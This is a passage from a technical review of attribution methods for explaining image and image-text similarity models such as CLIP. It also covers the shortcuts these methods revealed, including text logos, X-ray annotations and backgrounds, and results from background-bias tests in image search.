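f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r′) + f(r, r′) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The subtractions remove whatever score remains when one of the inputs is blank. The score for feature i of the first input and feature j of the second is

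Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) [Σₖ Jₖᵢ J′ₖⱼ] (bⱼ − r′ⱼ)

Here Jₖᵢ measures how strongly the k-th embedding number responds to feature i, averaged over a series of images that fade from the reference to the real input. J′ is the same average for the second input. Moeller and colleagues compute the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every embedding number with respect to every feature, at each of 50 steps and then average the tables.

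With one step and references of zero, the formula becomes Hessian × Product, the noisy baseline that BiLRP improves on. Averaging over more steps is meant to give a steadier result than a single gradient. It makes no difference in a ReLU network without biases if the reference is zero, because a dim copy of a picture has the same gradients as the picture itself. In a transformer, the gradients change between the reference and the picture, so the average can differ considerably from the gradient at the last step.

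The parts add up to the similarity score only if the three terms with a reference are close to zero. This is doubtful when both inputs are images, because both then have the same black reference, and the cosine of the black image with itself is 1. If two photographs have a cosine of 0.80 with each other and each has a cosine of 0.30 with the black image, the pair scores add up to 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 1 = 1.20. This total is the dot product of the two photographs' embeddings after the black image's embedding is subtracted from each. It may be a sensible quantity to explain, but it differs from the similarity score used to rank the gallery. Anyone using the method can compute the reference scores first to see how large the difference is.

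The first version avoided the gap by building the subtraction into the model, so Möller and colleagues had to fine-tune the model and replace the cosine with a dot product. For their best text model, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9, with both versions scored by cosine. The pair scores were exact, but they explained the altered model, not the one people were already using. The later version works on existing models but is approximate. Opitz and colleagues, who survey explanations of text similarity, say it correlates sufficiently with the exact version.

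Accuracy also depends on how far back through the layers the attribution goes. In one 12-layer text model, 50 steps reduced the error to about 0.005 at the ninth layer, but it took 1,000 steps to reduce it to 0.002 at the seventh. For earlier layers, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps. Moeller and colleagues therefore stop at the second-to-last hidden layer of CLIP. At that layer, as with the spatial decomposition, a patch holds information from elsewhere in the image, and they acknowledge that representations in such layers are not strictly tied to the input at the same position.

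For a picture and a caption, the method scores every combination of patch and word. For two pictures, it scores every pair of patches, one from each picture, which gives 38,416 scores if each picture has 14 by 14 patches. A user can draw a box around an object in one picture and see a heat map of what it matched in the other. This is probably the most useful output for a search engine, since a box around a bicycle would show whether it was matched with a bicycle or a wall. Moeller and colleagues show a few examples with two pictures, but their measurements are for pictures paired with captions.

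In one of those measurements, they selected the word for an object and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box people had drawn around the object. On the COCO collection of everyday photographs, it did 79.0% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP. A simplified one-step version reached 54.6%, and directly multiplying the final embeddings of patches and words, which resembles the spatial decomposition, reached 21.4%. They also tested pictures containing two different objects. A word's total score was positive with its own object in 97.1% of cases and negative with the other object in 65.6%, so the method can show evidence against a match as well as for it.

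As with AttnLRP's test on labelled objects, attribution outside the box may be correct if the model used the surroundings. Moeller and colleagues examined about 200 failures for each of three models, where a failure meant that less than a fifth of the positive attribution lay inside the box. About half came from scenes such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices, where the same objects usually appear together. They take this to mean that CLIP struggles to tell such objects apart. The failures could also be partly due to attribution error, because information about an object, such as a bat, is already mixed with information about the rest of the scene by the second-to-last layer.

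*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies the method to CLIP to find which parts of a sentence match which parts of a picture, as a step towards predicting where people look.

### Treating patches and words as players

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) also uses masking, but hides parts of both inputs at once. It borrows from game theory, treating image patches and words as players. The value of a group of players, called a coalition, is the similarity score when only those patches and words are visible.

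The method, which they call FIxLIP, looks for a simple formula that predicts the value of every coalition M:

predicted score(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the visible players and the second over all visible pairs. The term eᵢⱼ is the part of the score that appears only when i and j are both visible. In the object and grass example, where the score is a dot product, grass alone in both images gives a score of 30. Adding the object to the first image raises the score to 39, so the pair of object and grass gets 9, as it did in the table.

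No formula with single and pair terms fits every coalition of a real network, so FIxLIP minimises the squared error, giving a coalition of size |M| out of n players the weight

p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|)

This is equivalent to making each player visible with probability p. When p = 0.5, all coalitions have equal weight. A higher p gives more weight to nearly complete images and captions, which are more like the model's training data. The resulting pair terms are the weighted Banzhaf interactions. Shapley interactions, which are better known, weight coalitions differently and have no adjustable p.

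Unlike BiLRP and integrated Jacobians, FIxLIP also scores pairs of regions within one image. This can reveal an "overdetermined" match, which has two causes that are each sufficient. Suppose a zebra photograph is compared with a fixed second picture, and their similarity is 0.8 when only the zebra's stripes are visible, 0.8 when only the grass around it is visible, 0.9 with both and 0 with neither. Stripes and grass each get a score of 0.8, and their pair gets −0.7 (0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8). The negative score shows that either can largely replace the other. An attribution that only divides the 0.9 among regions of the two pictures cannot show this.

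There are too many possible coalitions to try them all, so Baniecki and colleagues sample them. Because the two encoders work separately, encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions takes 2,000 encodings and gives a million scores. Compared with sampling each combination separately, this made the model's part of the computation more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. Their main tests used about two million scores per explanation. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 words have 25,425 pairs, and two images of 196 patches each would have 76,636. Because these numbers are so large, for large inputs the researchers keep only the most important players or drop the pairs within each input.

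They compared the methods on composites of four photographs, with captions naming one to four objects. A word should score positively with its own photograph and negatively with the others. They measured the share of the total attribution with the expected sign, averaged over 500 inputs. A random attribution scores 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, a heat-map method | 0.68 | 0.28 |
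| Shapley values, one score per player | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The methods that don't score pairs fall towards chance as the caption names more objects, because they can't show which word goes with which photograph. Integrated Jacobians are slightly better at this than FIxLIP when there are two or more objects. FIxLIP does better in a test that adds or removes the patches and words an explanation ranks highest. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because integrated Jacobians leave out the effects of single patches and words, and of pairs within the image or within the caption. They also report that FIxLIP predicts the scores of masked inputs much better than the other methods, which is less surprising because it is fitted to minimise the error on such inputs.

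In one of their examples, the strongest pair joins "doll" in the caption to an image patch that reads "dollar". They say the model could be called right for the wrong reasons. Such a pair is easy to notice, but the formula has no separate term for a shortcut that needs three or more parts together. The fit also gets worse as the number of players grows. Their tests cover pictures and captions, so the method's accuracy on pairs of pictures is unknown.

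### Drawing lines between matching details

Biologists who identify animals from photographs had good explanations of why two images matched before they adopted deep networks. HotSpotter, an older program, compares small local details and draws lines between those that match, so a user can check each one. Giraffe specialists told Shrack and colleagues that the move to deep models had made predictions slower to verify. Their method, PAIR-X, draws similar lines for deep networks.

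PAIR-X first takes a grid of features from a layer near the middle of the network. It matches a position in one image to a position in the other only if each is the other's closest match. It then runs LRP from the cosine back to that layer, multiplies the relevance of the two positions in each match, and keeps the matches with the highest products (20 in the published pictures). Finally, it traces each of the top matches separately from that layer back to the pixels and gives each its own colour. The upper half of the resulting picture shows the two photographs with lines joining the matched positions, and the lower half shows the same photographs with each pair of matching details in the same colour.

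These lines are easier to read than a table of pair scores, but they do not divide the similarity score among the pairs. LRP gives each position one score, and PAIR-X chooses partners by how alike their features are at the middle layer. In the dog and rug example, it could join dog to dog even if the later layers had matched each dog with the rug of the same colour. The product of two relevances also does not measure how much the pair added to the cosine, and two negative relevances would give a high product. Since each position can have only one partner and most matches are then dropped, a large background that contributes a little everywhere may leave few lines, although PAIR-X did draw matches in the background of one pair of bird photographs.

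Shrack and colleagues tested PAIR-X on 34 animal datasets and Oxford5k, a collection of building photographs, mainly with the animal re-identification model MiewID. They asked whether correctly matched image pairs looked more plausible than incorrectly matched pairs with a similar cosine. Their main measure of plausibility is whether the matches between the two pictures follow a single geometric alignment, as they would if both pictures showed the same flat pattern from different angles. The resulting score is zero when the two groups look equally plausible and negative when the incorrect pairs look more plausible.

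The number was positive for 28 of the 34 animal datasets, including 0.57 for giraffes and 0.74 for one set of cows, and was 0.37 for the buildings. It was slightly negative for dog faces (−0.01) and lions (−0.05). PAIR-X could therefore help a user reject some wrong matches that the cosine does not reject. The measure is less informative about shortcuts, because two photographs of different animals in front of the same rock would also align well.

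The results depend on the model as well as the species. When MegaDescriptor replaced MiewID, the number for dog faces rose from −0.01 to 0.62, and the number for the set of cows fell from 0.74 to 0.00. Shrack and colleagues describe the two models' results as similar with small variations, which understates these changes. A user would need to repeat the test with their own model and species.

They also interviewed three experts in giraffe identification, who routinely review five to twenty candidate matches for each query. All three preferred PAIR-X to Grad-CAM++, a heat-map method that often highlights the whole side of the giraffe. They disagreed about whether PAIR-X was better than HotSpotter, which draws lines between matching points. One had long experience with HotSpotter and preferred it, although it could not handle the size of the current database. Another had never used it and thought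 it drew too many lines. The interviews are limited evidence for a general verdict, because there were only three experts and all of them work on giraffes, one of the species on which PAIR-X performs best. The interviews also recorded the experts' preferences, not how often they accepted a wrong match, and in the fashion study everyone approved of maps that did not visibly help them.

PAIR-X can be misleading for animals that share a body plan and lack distinctive markings. Given two different dogs of the same breed, it tends to draw lines connecting eyes to eyes and nose to nose. The lines may reflect what raised the score, but they look just as convincing for a wrong match as for a correct one. Shrack and colleagues found the same problem with cats and sea stars without such markings. The explanations also get worse when the two poses differ greatly, and the LRP step was numerically unstable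 on vision transformers.

### How the methods compare

The costs below are for one pair of inputs. BiLRP is included for comparison.

| Method | First or second order | Access needed | Cost | Model types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial decomposition | First as published; second if both embeddings are expanded | Last grid of features | One forward pass per image | Convolutional networks that end in average or max pooling |
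| Masking with attributes (RISE and SANE) | First, plus a word | Scores for the map; embeddings and labelled attributes for the word | One forward pass per masked copy, plus training the attribute network | Any image similarity model |
| BiLRP | Second | All layers | One backward pass per embedding number and image | ReLU networks; transformers with extra rules |
| Integrated Jacobians | Second | Gradients | For each input, 50 steps with a gradient for every embedding number, through the last layers only | Any differentiable model with separate encoders |
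| Weighted Banzhaf interactions (FIxLIP) | First and second | Scores; embeddings for the faster sampling | About two million scores from masked inputs | Image–text encoders; not tested on pairs of images |
| PAIR-X | First-order relevance with matched positions | All layers | About 5 seconds on a GPU or 17 on a CPU for ten coloured matches | Convolutional networks; unstable on vision transformers |

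## What have attributions shown general-purpose models matching on?

In 2020, Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP on photographs for the first time, to examine matches made by VGG-16. They showed six pairs from Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of everyday scenes. Two copies of the same picture matched on the eyes, nose and ears, and two aeroplanes matched on their front ends. Apart from the pair with the white calf, the only unexpected match was between a horse's muzzle and a sheep's head. This looks more like a confusion between two animals than a shortcut, because heads are a sensible thing to compare.

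Sports videos gave clearer examples. To measure how well VGG-16 recognises the same content when it moves, the researchers divided the average similarity of nearby video frames by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. This ratio rose from 2.30 at an early layer to 4.00 at the last one, which suggests that the later layers handle movement well. For a diver turning in the air, BiLRP traced the similarity to the parts of her body. But for a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable part came from the corner flag behind him, and for a golfer it came from a small red object in the grass. A stationary flag makes two frames similar without testing how the model handles movement. The ratio of 4.00 may therefore overstate the model's ability, though we can't tell by how much from a few selected frames.

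The model also gave high similarity scores to two pairs of illustrations from old astronomy books. In each pair, one drawing contained a rotated version of the other's content. BiLRP traced the scores mainly to elements at the centre and border that were not rotated.

On the numeric tables in those books, Eberle and colleagues compared VGG-16 with a network they had designed to detect pairs of neighbouring digits. They gave both models two tables with identical content. The specialised network matched identical digits even when they were in different places on the page. VGG-16 relied partly on the tables' borders and did not distinguish between different pairs of digits. The researchers argue that this one pair of tables was enough to choose between the models. One pair can reveal a fault in VGG-16, but the specialised network might still have faults on other tables.

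On pairs of face photographs, attributions showed that the last layer of VGG-16 matched only a few features, such as the eyes or the nose, while a middle layer matched a broader set. The researchers suspected that the last layer had discarded details needed to tell people apart, so they trained classifiers on each layer to name the person. On a collection with 605 people, accuracy was 62% with the middle layer and 19% with the last. On another with 61 people, it was 92% with the middle layer and 75% with the last. These results support their suspicion but don't show which details were missing.

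### Annotations on X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP on newer models that, unlike VGG-16, learn without class labels, and that other developers build on. One was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. It matched X-rays on text-like annotations, as the pairs of COVID-19 scans showed.

A classifier built on the embeddings can inherit this fault. The COVID-19 classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues trained is linear, so they could write its output as a weighted sum of similarity scores:

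f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + θ

Here k(x, xᵢ) is the dot product between the embeddings of the new scan x and the training scan xᵢ, αᵢ is the weight of that training scan, and θ is a constant. The classifier predicts COVID-19 when the result is above zero. If a new scan has annotations like those on the positive training scans, its similarity to them raises the result, whatever the lungs look like.

The classifier's data made such a shortcut useful. All the positive scans came from a GitHub collection that combines many sources, while 94% of the negative training scans came from a single hospital at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Recognising which collection a scan came from therefore worked almost as well as recognising the disease. The test set had 70 positive scans, all from GitHub, and 70 negative scans, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub. A classifier that labelled every GitHub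 scan positive and every NIH scan negative would reach a balanced accuracy of 82.1% without using any information from the lungs, compared with 88.6% for the actual classifier.

The model did use more than the collection a scan came from, since it correctly classified 15 of the 25 negative GitHub scans. It labeled the other ten as positive, a false positive rate of 40%, but with so few scans the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be a serious problem in a diagnostic tool.

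Kauffmann and colleagues blame the annotations. In heat maps of the classifier, evidence against COVID-19 often came from annotations in the upper right corner. The negative GitHub scans have different annotations from the NIH scans, so their annotations don't push the result towards negative. In a plot of the embeddings, the scans also clustered more by collection than by disease. This explanation is plausible, but the collections may also differ in equipment, image processing or the patients' condition. The researchers don't report erasing the annotations and running the classifier again, which would have separated these causes. They call the reliance on annotations systematic, but support this with example pairs and averaged heat maps rather than a count of matches.

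### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

The same team ran a more direct test on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using CLIP and two models that learn from pictures alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. For two garbage trucks, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to a text logo in the lower left corner of both pictures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. For photographs of people holding fish, all three models matched the people, CLIP mainly by their faces and the other two by their bodies. A model trained with class labels matched the fish.

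These findings came from chosen pairs of images, so the researchers next measured how the shortcuts affected classification. They trained classifiers on each model's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then added a logo like the one on the garbage trucks to every truck test picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures in which a detection program found a person, and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the kind of fish.

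BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, has announced that the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The preprint of August 2024 gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish with people, reweighted | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
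| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is strong evidence because the logo was the only change to the pictures. Adding it lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and the other models' accuracy by less than one. (The preprint's supplement gives CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6% in its text and 85.0% in its tables, but the text also describes a drop of almost five points, which fits the 85.0% figure.) CLIP's errors are further evidence of the logo's effect. With the logo added, CLIP got 78 of the 400 pictures wrong, and 43 of those errors (55.1%) were other kinds of truck that it called garbage trucks. Pictures wrongly called garbage trucks made up less than 15% of the other models' errors.

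The evidence for the fish is weaker. The researchers selected different photographs instead of editing the same ones, and the new photographs may be harder. The model trained with labels lost 2.0 points on pictures with people, although it had matched the fish in the BiLRP example. SimCLR lost 3.6, only slightly more, and about as much on pictures without people. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points with people and 2.0 without, which is much clearer evidence that the people caused the loss. CLIP's loss of 2.7 is close to that of the model trained with labels, so the claim that CLIP matched faces depends mostly on the attributions.

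The errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins suggest that these models rely on the people in the pictures. Six of the 16 kinds of fish, including salmon and sturgeon, appear with people most often. When these two models misidentified a fish in a picture with people, they chose one of those six kinds more than 70% of the time. The figure for the model trained with labels was 55.4%.

These accuracies are all for classifiers built on the embeddings, not for image search. Training a classifier can reduce the weight given to a misleading feature, but a dot-product search uses the embeddings unchanged. The logo could therefore affect a CLIP search more than the 4.5-point drop suggests, though Kauffmann and colleagues did not test this.

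### Removing the features that respond to text

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to remove the logo shortcut from CLIP itself. An early layer of the network produces many feature maps, each of which records where a certain visual pattern appears. They found the maps that responded most strongly to text and removed them. The supplement shows how the truck accuracy changed with the number removed:

| Feature maps removed | Original pictures | Logo added |
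|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps recovered nearly all the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. Removing 20 also eliminated the effect of the logo, but lowered accuracy by almost four points on both sets. Someone applying the repair to another model would need a similar test to decide how many maps to remove.

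The researchers favour changing the underlying model because every system built on it then benefits. This is a good argument if text is a nuisance in all those systems, but the repair could worsen a search for trucks with a particular company's name, which needs the model to respond to text. The researchers measured the repair's effect only on truck classification and did not apply it to PubMedCLIP, where the text had more worrying consequences. They offer no corresponding repair for the fish images. Removing the response to people would probably not be enough, because their attributions suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins barely respond to the fish.

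A shortcut can be something no one would notice. Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a simple fault detector that compares a product's picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of good products. Using LRP, they traced part of its score to very fine detail in the background, such as the grain of the wood. When they resized the pictures with a smoother method, this detail disappeared and the share of faults the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the pictures during both training and testing restored its performance. Lines between matching objects would have helped little here, because the detail covered the whole picture.

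### Searching CLIP's embeddings for unexpected features

BiLRP explains one pair at a time, so someone has to choose the pairs. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) instead searched CLIP for features that raise the similarity score between a picture and a caption when they shouldn't. CLIP computes this score as the cosine of the two embeddings.

They began with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the output of CLIP's last layer as a sum of simpler components:

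x = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + b + ε

Each vⱼ is a fixed direction, and aⱼ is how strongly it is present in the picture. The term b is a constant, and ε is the part the sum does not reproduce. At most 64 of the 30,000 components can be active for one picture. This limit makes each component more likely to stand for something recognisable, such as stripes or a watermark. To see what a component stands for, the researchers look at the pictures in which it is strongest.

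They then estimate how much the similarity score y would fall if a component were absent, by multiplying aⱼ by the gradient of y with respect to aⱼ. Apart from a small approximation, this equals

Rⱼ = sⱼ [cos(uⱼ, t) − y cos(uⱼ, z)]

where z and t are the embeddings of the picture and the caption, uⱼ is the component's direction among the embeddings, and sⱼ measures its strength in this picture. The first cosine is high if the component agrees with the caption. The subtraction is needed because a component that points in much the same direction as the picture's embedding also makes that embedding longer, which lowers the cosine with the caption.

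Suppose the picture and caption have a cosine of 0.25, and two components each have a cosine of 0.5 with the picture. The first has a cosine of 0.30 with the caption, so its bracket is 0.30 − 0.25×0.5 = 0.175 and it raises the score. The second has a cosine of 0.10 with the caption, so its bracket is −0.025 and it lowers the score, even though its cosine with the caption is positive. These values estimate each component's effect, but they don't divide the score into shares, because the contributions of all the terms add up to zero, as they do in the gradient-based split of a cosine between two pictures.

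To find faults, Dreyer and colleagues first recorded how much each component normally contributes when CLIP compares pictures of an ImageNet class with the name of that class. They then looked for pictures of other things that CLIP scored almost as high for the same name. If a component contributed far more to these scores than usual (over three standard deviations above its average), they flagged it and inspected the pictures by hand. In one CLIP model, this gave 232 cases:

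| Type of fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Features that often accompany the object | 57 |
| Writing in the picture | 21 |

Two thirds of these cases are problems with language. If a user types "crane" and gets a construction machine instead of a bird, CLIP has matched the picture with a correct meaning of the word. Only the 78 cases in the last two rows resemble the shortcuts in the truck and fish photographs. The numbers count types of mistake, not pictures, so they show that such faults are varied but don't measure how often a user would encounter one.

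The search found features that nobody had listed beforehand. Some components were strong in certain pictures but did not fit any ImageNet class name, and these included ones for image captions, watermarks, car logos and the letter O or digit 0. This agrees with Kauffmann and colleagues' finding that CLIP responds to writing. However, finding a watermark component doesn't prove that watermarks decide any matches. Most of the components were also hard to interpret, so a shortcut among them could have gone unnoticed.

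Shortcut errors also depend on how a system uses the embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues collected pictures with misleading features and compared recognising a class by matching pictures with its name to training a linear classifier on the picture embeddings. The classifiers were more easily misled by features that often accompany an object, while name matching did worse with ambiguous words and writing in the picture. Larger CLIP models generally did better. Putting the name into a phrase such as "an image of…" helped more with writing than with ambiguous words.

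A classifier can amplify a shortcut in the embeddings it uses. In one study, researchers trained a classifier to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin images. Two of the components that contributed most to a "not melanoma" result represented red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the test pictures reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other pictures from 68.1% to 82.8%. This test is much better evidence than the attribution alone, because the researchers changed the suspected feature and measured the effect.

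They repaired the classifier by randomly varying the red component in its training embeddings, so that redness no longer helped predict the answer. Adding red then reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. Unlike the removal of CLIP's text features, this repair leaves the embeddings unchanged, so two skin pictures could still match on their red backgrounds in an image search that used the same model.

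### Separating background errors from object errors

*Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, estimates the share of CLIP's mistakes that come from the background, which none of the results above gives. It uses a masking method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which sorts a picture's patches into groups with similar embeddings, such as one for a bird and another for the water around it. CCI then hides one group at a time and measures how far the picture's cosine similarity with a caption falls. If hiding the bird lowers the cosine by 0.06, hiding the water by 0.03 and hiding the sky by 0.01, their shares of the total drop are 60%, 30% and 10%.

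Painting over a region can mislead a model, because a black patch is itself unusual. CCI instead blocks the model's attention to the hidden patches in every layer, so the rest of the picture can't draw information from them. To test its maps, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise and tracked how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. When CLIP had to find a picture from its caption, a search counted as correct if the picture was among the top five results. The area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.106 for CCI and 0.267 for the next best method.

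Hiding one group at a time can still miss a shortcut if the bird alone or the water alone is enough to produce the match.

Agarwal and colleagues labelled each of CLIP's errors as object-driven or background-driven by comparing its CCI map with masks of the object and the background. On ImageNet, 9.1% of the errors were background-driven. They also tested CLIP on CounterAnimals, which divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set according to how well CLIP recognises the animals against different backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set wrong, but the background-driven share of the errors was similar, at 6.23% and 7.26%. By this measure, background-driven errors explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

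These figures may be too low, because an attribution can fall partly on the object and partly on the background. The researchers measure overlap by dividing the area two regions share by their combined area. Suppose the object fills 20% of a picture and the highlighted region fills 12%, with 4% on the object and 8% on the background. The overlap with the object is 4/28, or 0.14, and with the background it is 8/84, or 0.10. If the larger overlap decides the label, this error counts as object-driven even though two thirds of the highlighted region is background.

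The error counts also leave out shortcut matches that give the correct answer, however common they are. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it.

Agarwal and colleagues then made the COVAR collection by editing ImageNet photographs. They placed objects from 33 classes against 20 backgrounds each and also changed features such as the object's size and the viewpoint. They tested 18 models on COVAR. The table shows four of them, with accuracy first and the background-driven share of the errors in brackets.

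| CLIP model (training data) | New background | New viewpoint | New object size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% (14.0%) | 21.8% (14.5%) | 22.1% (38.2%) |
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% (15.6%) | 26.1% (16.8%) | 25.0% (33.9%) |
| ViT-B/32 (DataComp) | 55.8% (23.6%) | 28.5% (22.9%) | 24.2% (50.7%) |
| ViT-B/16 (DataComp) | 55.7% (14.2%) | 27.7% (15.7%) | 27.2% (30.5%) |

Changing the viewpoint and changing the object's size lower accuracy by similar amounts, but only the size change greatly increases the background-driven share. This supports the researchers' main point that a drop in accuracy does not by itself show reliance on the background. They also suggest that smaller patches (16 pixels wide in ViT-B/16, versus 32 in ViT-B/32) reduce this reliance. The DataComp results are consistent with this, but for the OpenAI models, the background-driven share on new backgrounds is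 slightly higher with the smaller patches.

The results with new backgrounds show a problem with the labels. The new backgrounds lowered a ViT-B/16 model's average accuracy by 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. The two ViT-B/16 models in the table were wrong on 44% to 48% of the edited pictures, so about half of those errors appeared only after the edit. Yet CCI labels no more than 16% of the errors background-driven. The editing program may have damaged some objects. The old background may also have helped the model, which then failed when it had to rely on the object. The attribution for such an error would fall on the object, although changing the background caused the mistake.

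These low percentages also can't be applied to searches that compare two pictures, because a picture doesn't specify what to match on the way a caption does. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for trucks and the second for watermarks. A picture of a truck with a watermark has the embedding (2, 3), a picture of a bus with the same watermark has (0, 3), and the caption "truck" has (1, 0). The dot product of the truck picture and the caption is 2, all of it from the truck, while the dot product of the two pictures is 9, all of it from the watermark.

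## How much do image search results depend on the background and the camera?

Changing a picture's background and repeating the search shows how much its matches depend on the background. Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, ran this test on image search networks. Deep metric learning trains a network to give nearby embeddings to pictures of the same item and distant embeddings to pictures of different items. They used three standard collections: cars sorted by model, birds sorted by species, and eBay products, where photographs from the same product page count as the same item.

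They cut out the objects with U²-Net, a network that finds the most prominent object in a picture and returns a mask. On a sample they checked by hand, the masks covered more than 90% of the object on average. This check did not count old background left inside the mask, and any such background would make the test milder. They placed each object on a background picked at random from 100 stock photographs, such as plain colours, gradients and abstract patterns. They edited every test picture, both queries and gallery, and ran the test five times.

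They scored the rankings with mean average precision at R (MAP@R), where R is the number of correct gallery images for a query. It works like mAP, except that correct images ranked below place R add nothing to the score. If a query's four correct images rank first, third, fifth and sixth, its score is (1 + 0 + 2/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.42. The table gives MAP@R in percent, before and after the change of background, for five loss functions, the formulas that a network minimises during training.

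| Loss function | Cars | Birds | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 15.22 → 13.31 | 20.27 → 12.47 | 37.98 → 4.17 |
| Triplet | 15.33 → 13.40 | 18.29 → 10.94 | 36.71 → 6.05 |
| Multi-similarity | 18.80 → 16.25 | 19.19 → 12.21 | 39.65 → 6.51 |
| ArcFace | 16.25 → 13.63 | 20.66 → 12.87 | 40.50 → 6.98 |
| Normalised softmax | 18.06 → 15.36 | 20.18 → 12.41 | 41.52 → 7.67 |

The first three losses compare training pictures with one another, and the last two sort them into classes. This makes little difference. The product models lose 82% to 89% of their original score, the bird models 36% to 40% and the car models 13% to 16%. (Kobs and Hotho put the loss on cars at around 20%, which is more than their own figures give.)

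The image collection matters far more than the loss function, and Kobs and Hotho suggest why. An eBay seller often photographs an item in one place, so the carpet under a lamp identifies the listing about as well as the lamp does. A bird's habitat narrows down its species but doesn't determine it. The cars appear in many different places, so their backgrounds do little to identify the car model. Kobs and Hotho did not test this explanation, but a result for CLIP also suggests that the data matters. Agarwal and colleagues compared several versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds and found that performance fell for largely the same classes in each version, though the relative drop for one class was 80% in one version and 20% in another.

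Kobs and Hotho gave a product model a picture of a bicycle against a white studio backdrop, then a picture of the same bicycle edited onto a brick wall. The first search returned only pictures with white backgrounds, and the second returned only pictures with brick-like patterns. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the fall from 37.98% to 4.17%.

That fall is somewhat larger than it would be if the new background were merely uninformative, because the edit replaces a helpful clue with a misleading one. With 100 backgrounds, about one gallery picture in a hundred shares the query's new background, and hardly any of these show the same product.

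### How much of the attribution falls on the object

Kobs and Hotho also computed heat maps for single pictures and measured how much of the attribution fell on the object. The raw share would favour pictures with large objects, since an object that fills 60% of a picture gets 60% of an attribution spread evenly over it. Their score corrects for this:

score = (a − f) / (1 − f)

The score is (a − f) / (1 − f), where f is the object's share of the picture's area and a is its share of the attribution. It is 1 if all the attribution falls on the object and 0 if the object's share of the attribution equals its share of the area. An object that fills 30% of the picture and receives 65% of the attribution scores (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.5.

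With the contrastive loss, the average score was 0.50 on cars, 0.25 on birds and 0.07 on products. The three ranked in the same order in the background test, which is some reassurance about both methods. If an object fills 30% of the picture, a score of 0.07 means that the object gets about 35% of the attribution and the background gets 65%. Because no average was negative, Kobs and Hotho conclude that even the ordinary models focus mostly on the foreground, but this doesn't follow for products.

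### Training with replaced backgrounds

To make the same models depend less on the background, Kobs and Hotho trained them on pictures whose backgrounds had been replaced with ones from a second set of 100 stock photographs. The background then no longer helps to predict which pictures belong together. The trained models need no masks, so searching takes no longer than before.

With the contrastive loss, the product score rose from 4.17% to 24.09% on pictures with replaced backgrounds and fell from 37.98% to 31.52% on the original pictures. Much of that 6.5-point drop may not matter to shoppers, whose own photographs will have different backgrounds from the shop's. Kobs and Hotho call the 37.98% score misleading because a query and its correct matches in the original test usually come from the same seller's home.

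Background can't be the whole explanation for every loss function. With ArcFace, the score on the original products fell from 40.50% to 22.25% after retraining, and the score on replaced backgrounds was only 16.53%, well below those of the other retrained models. The training probably went less well, since Kobs and Hotho reused settings that others had tuned for ordinary pictures. On cars and birds, the retrained models mostly matched the ordinary ones on the original pictures and beat them on the edited ones. The exception was the model retrained on cars with the multi-similarity loss, which did worse on both.

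### Do the models fail because the edited pictures are strange?

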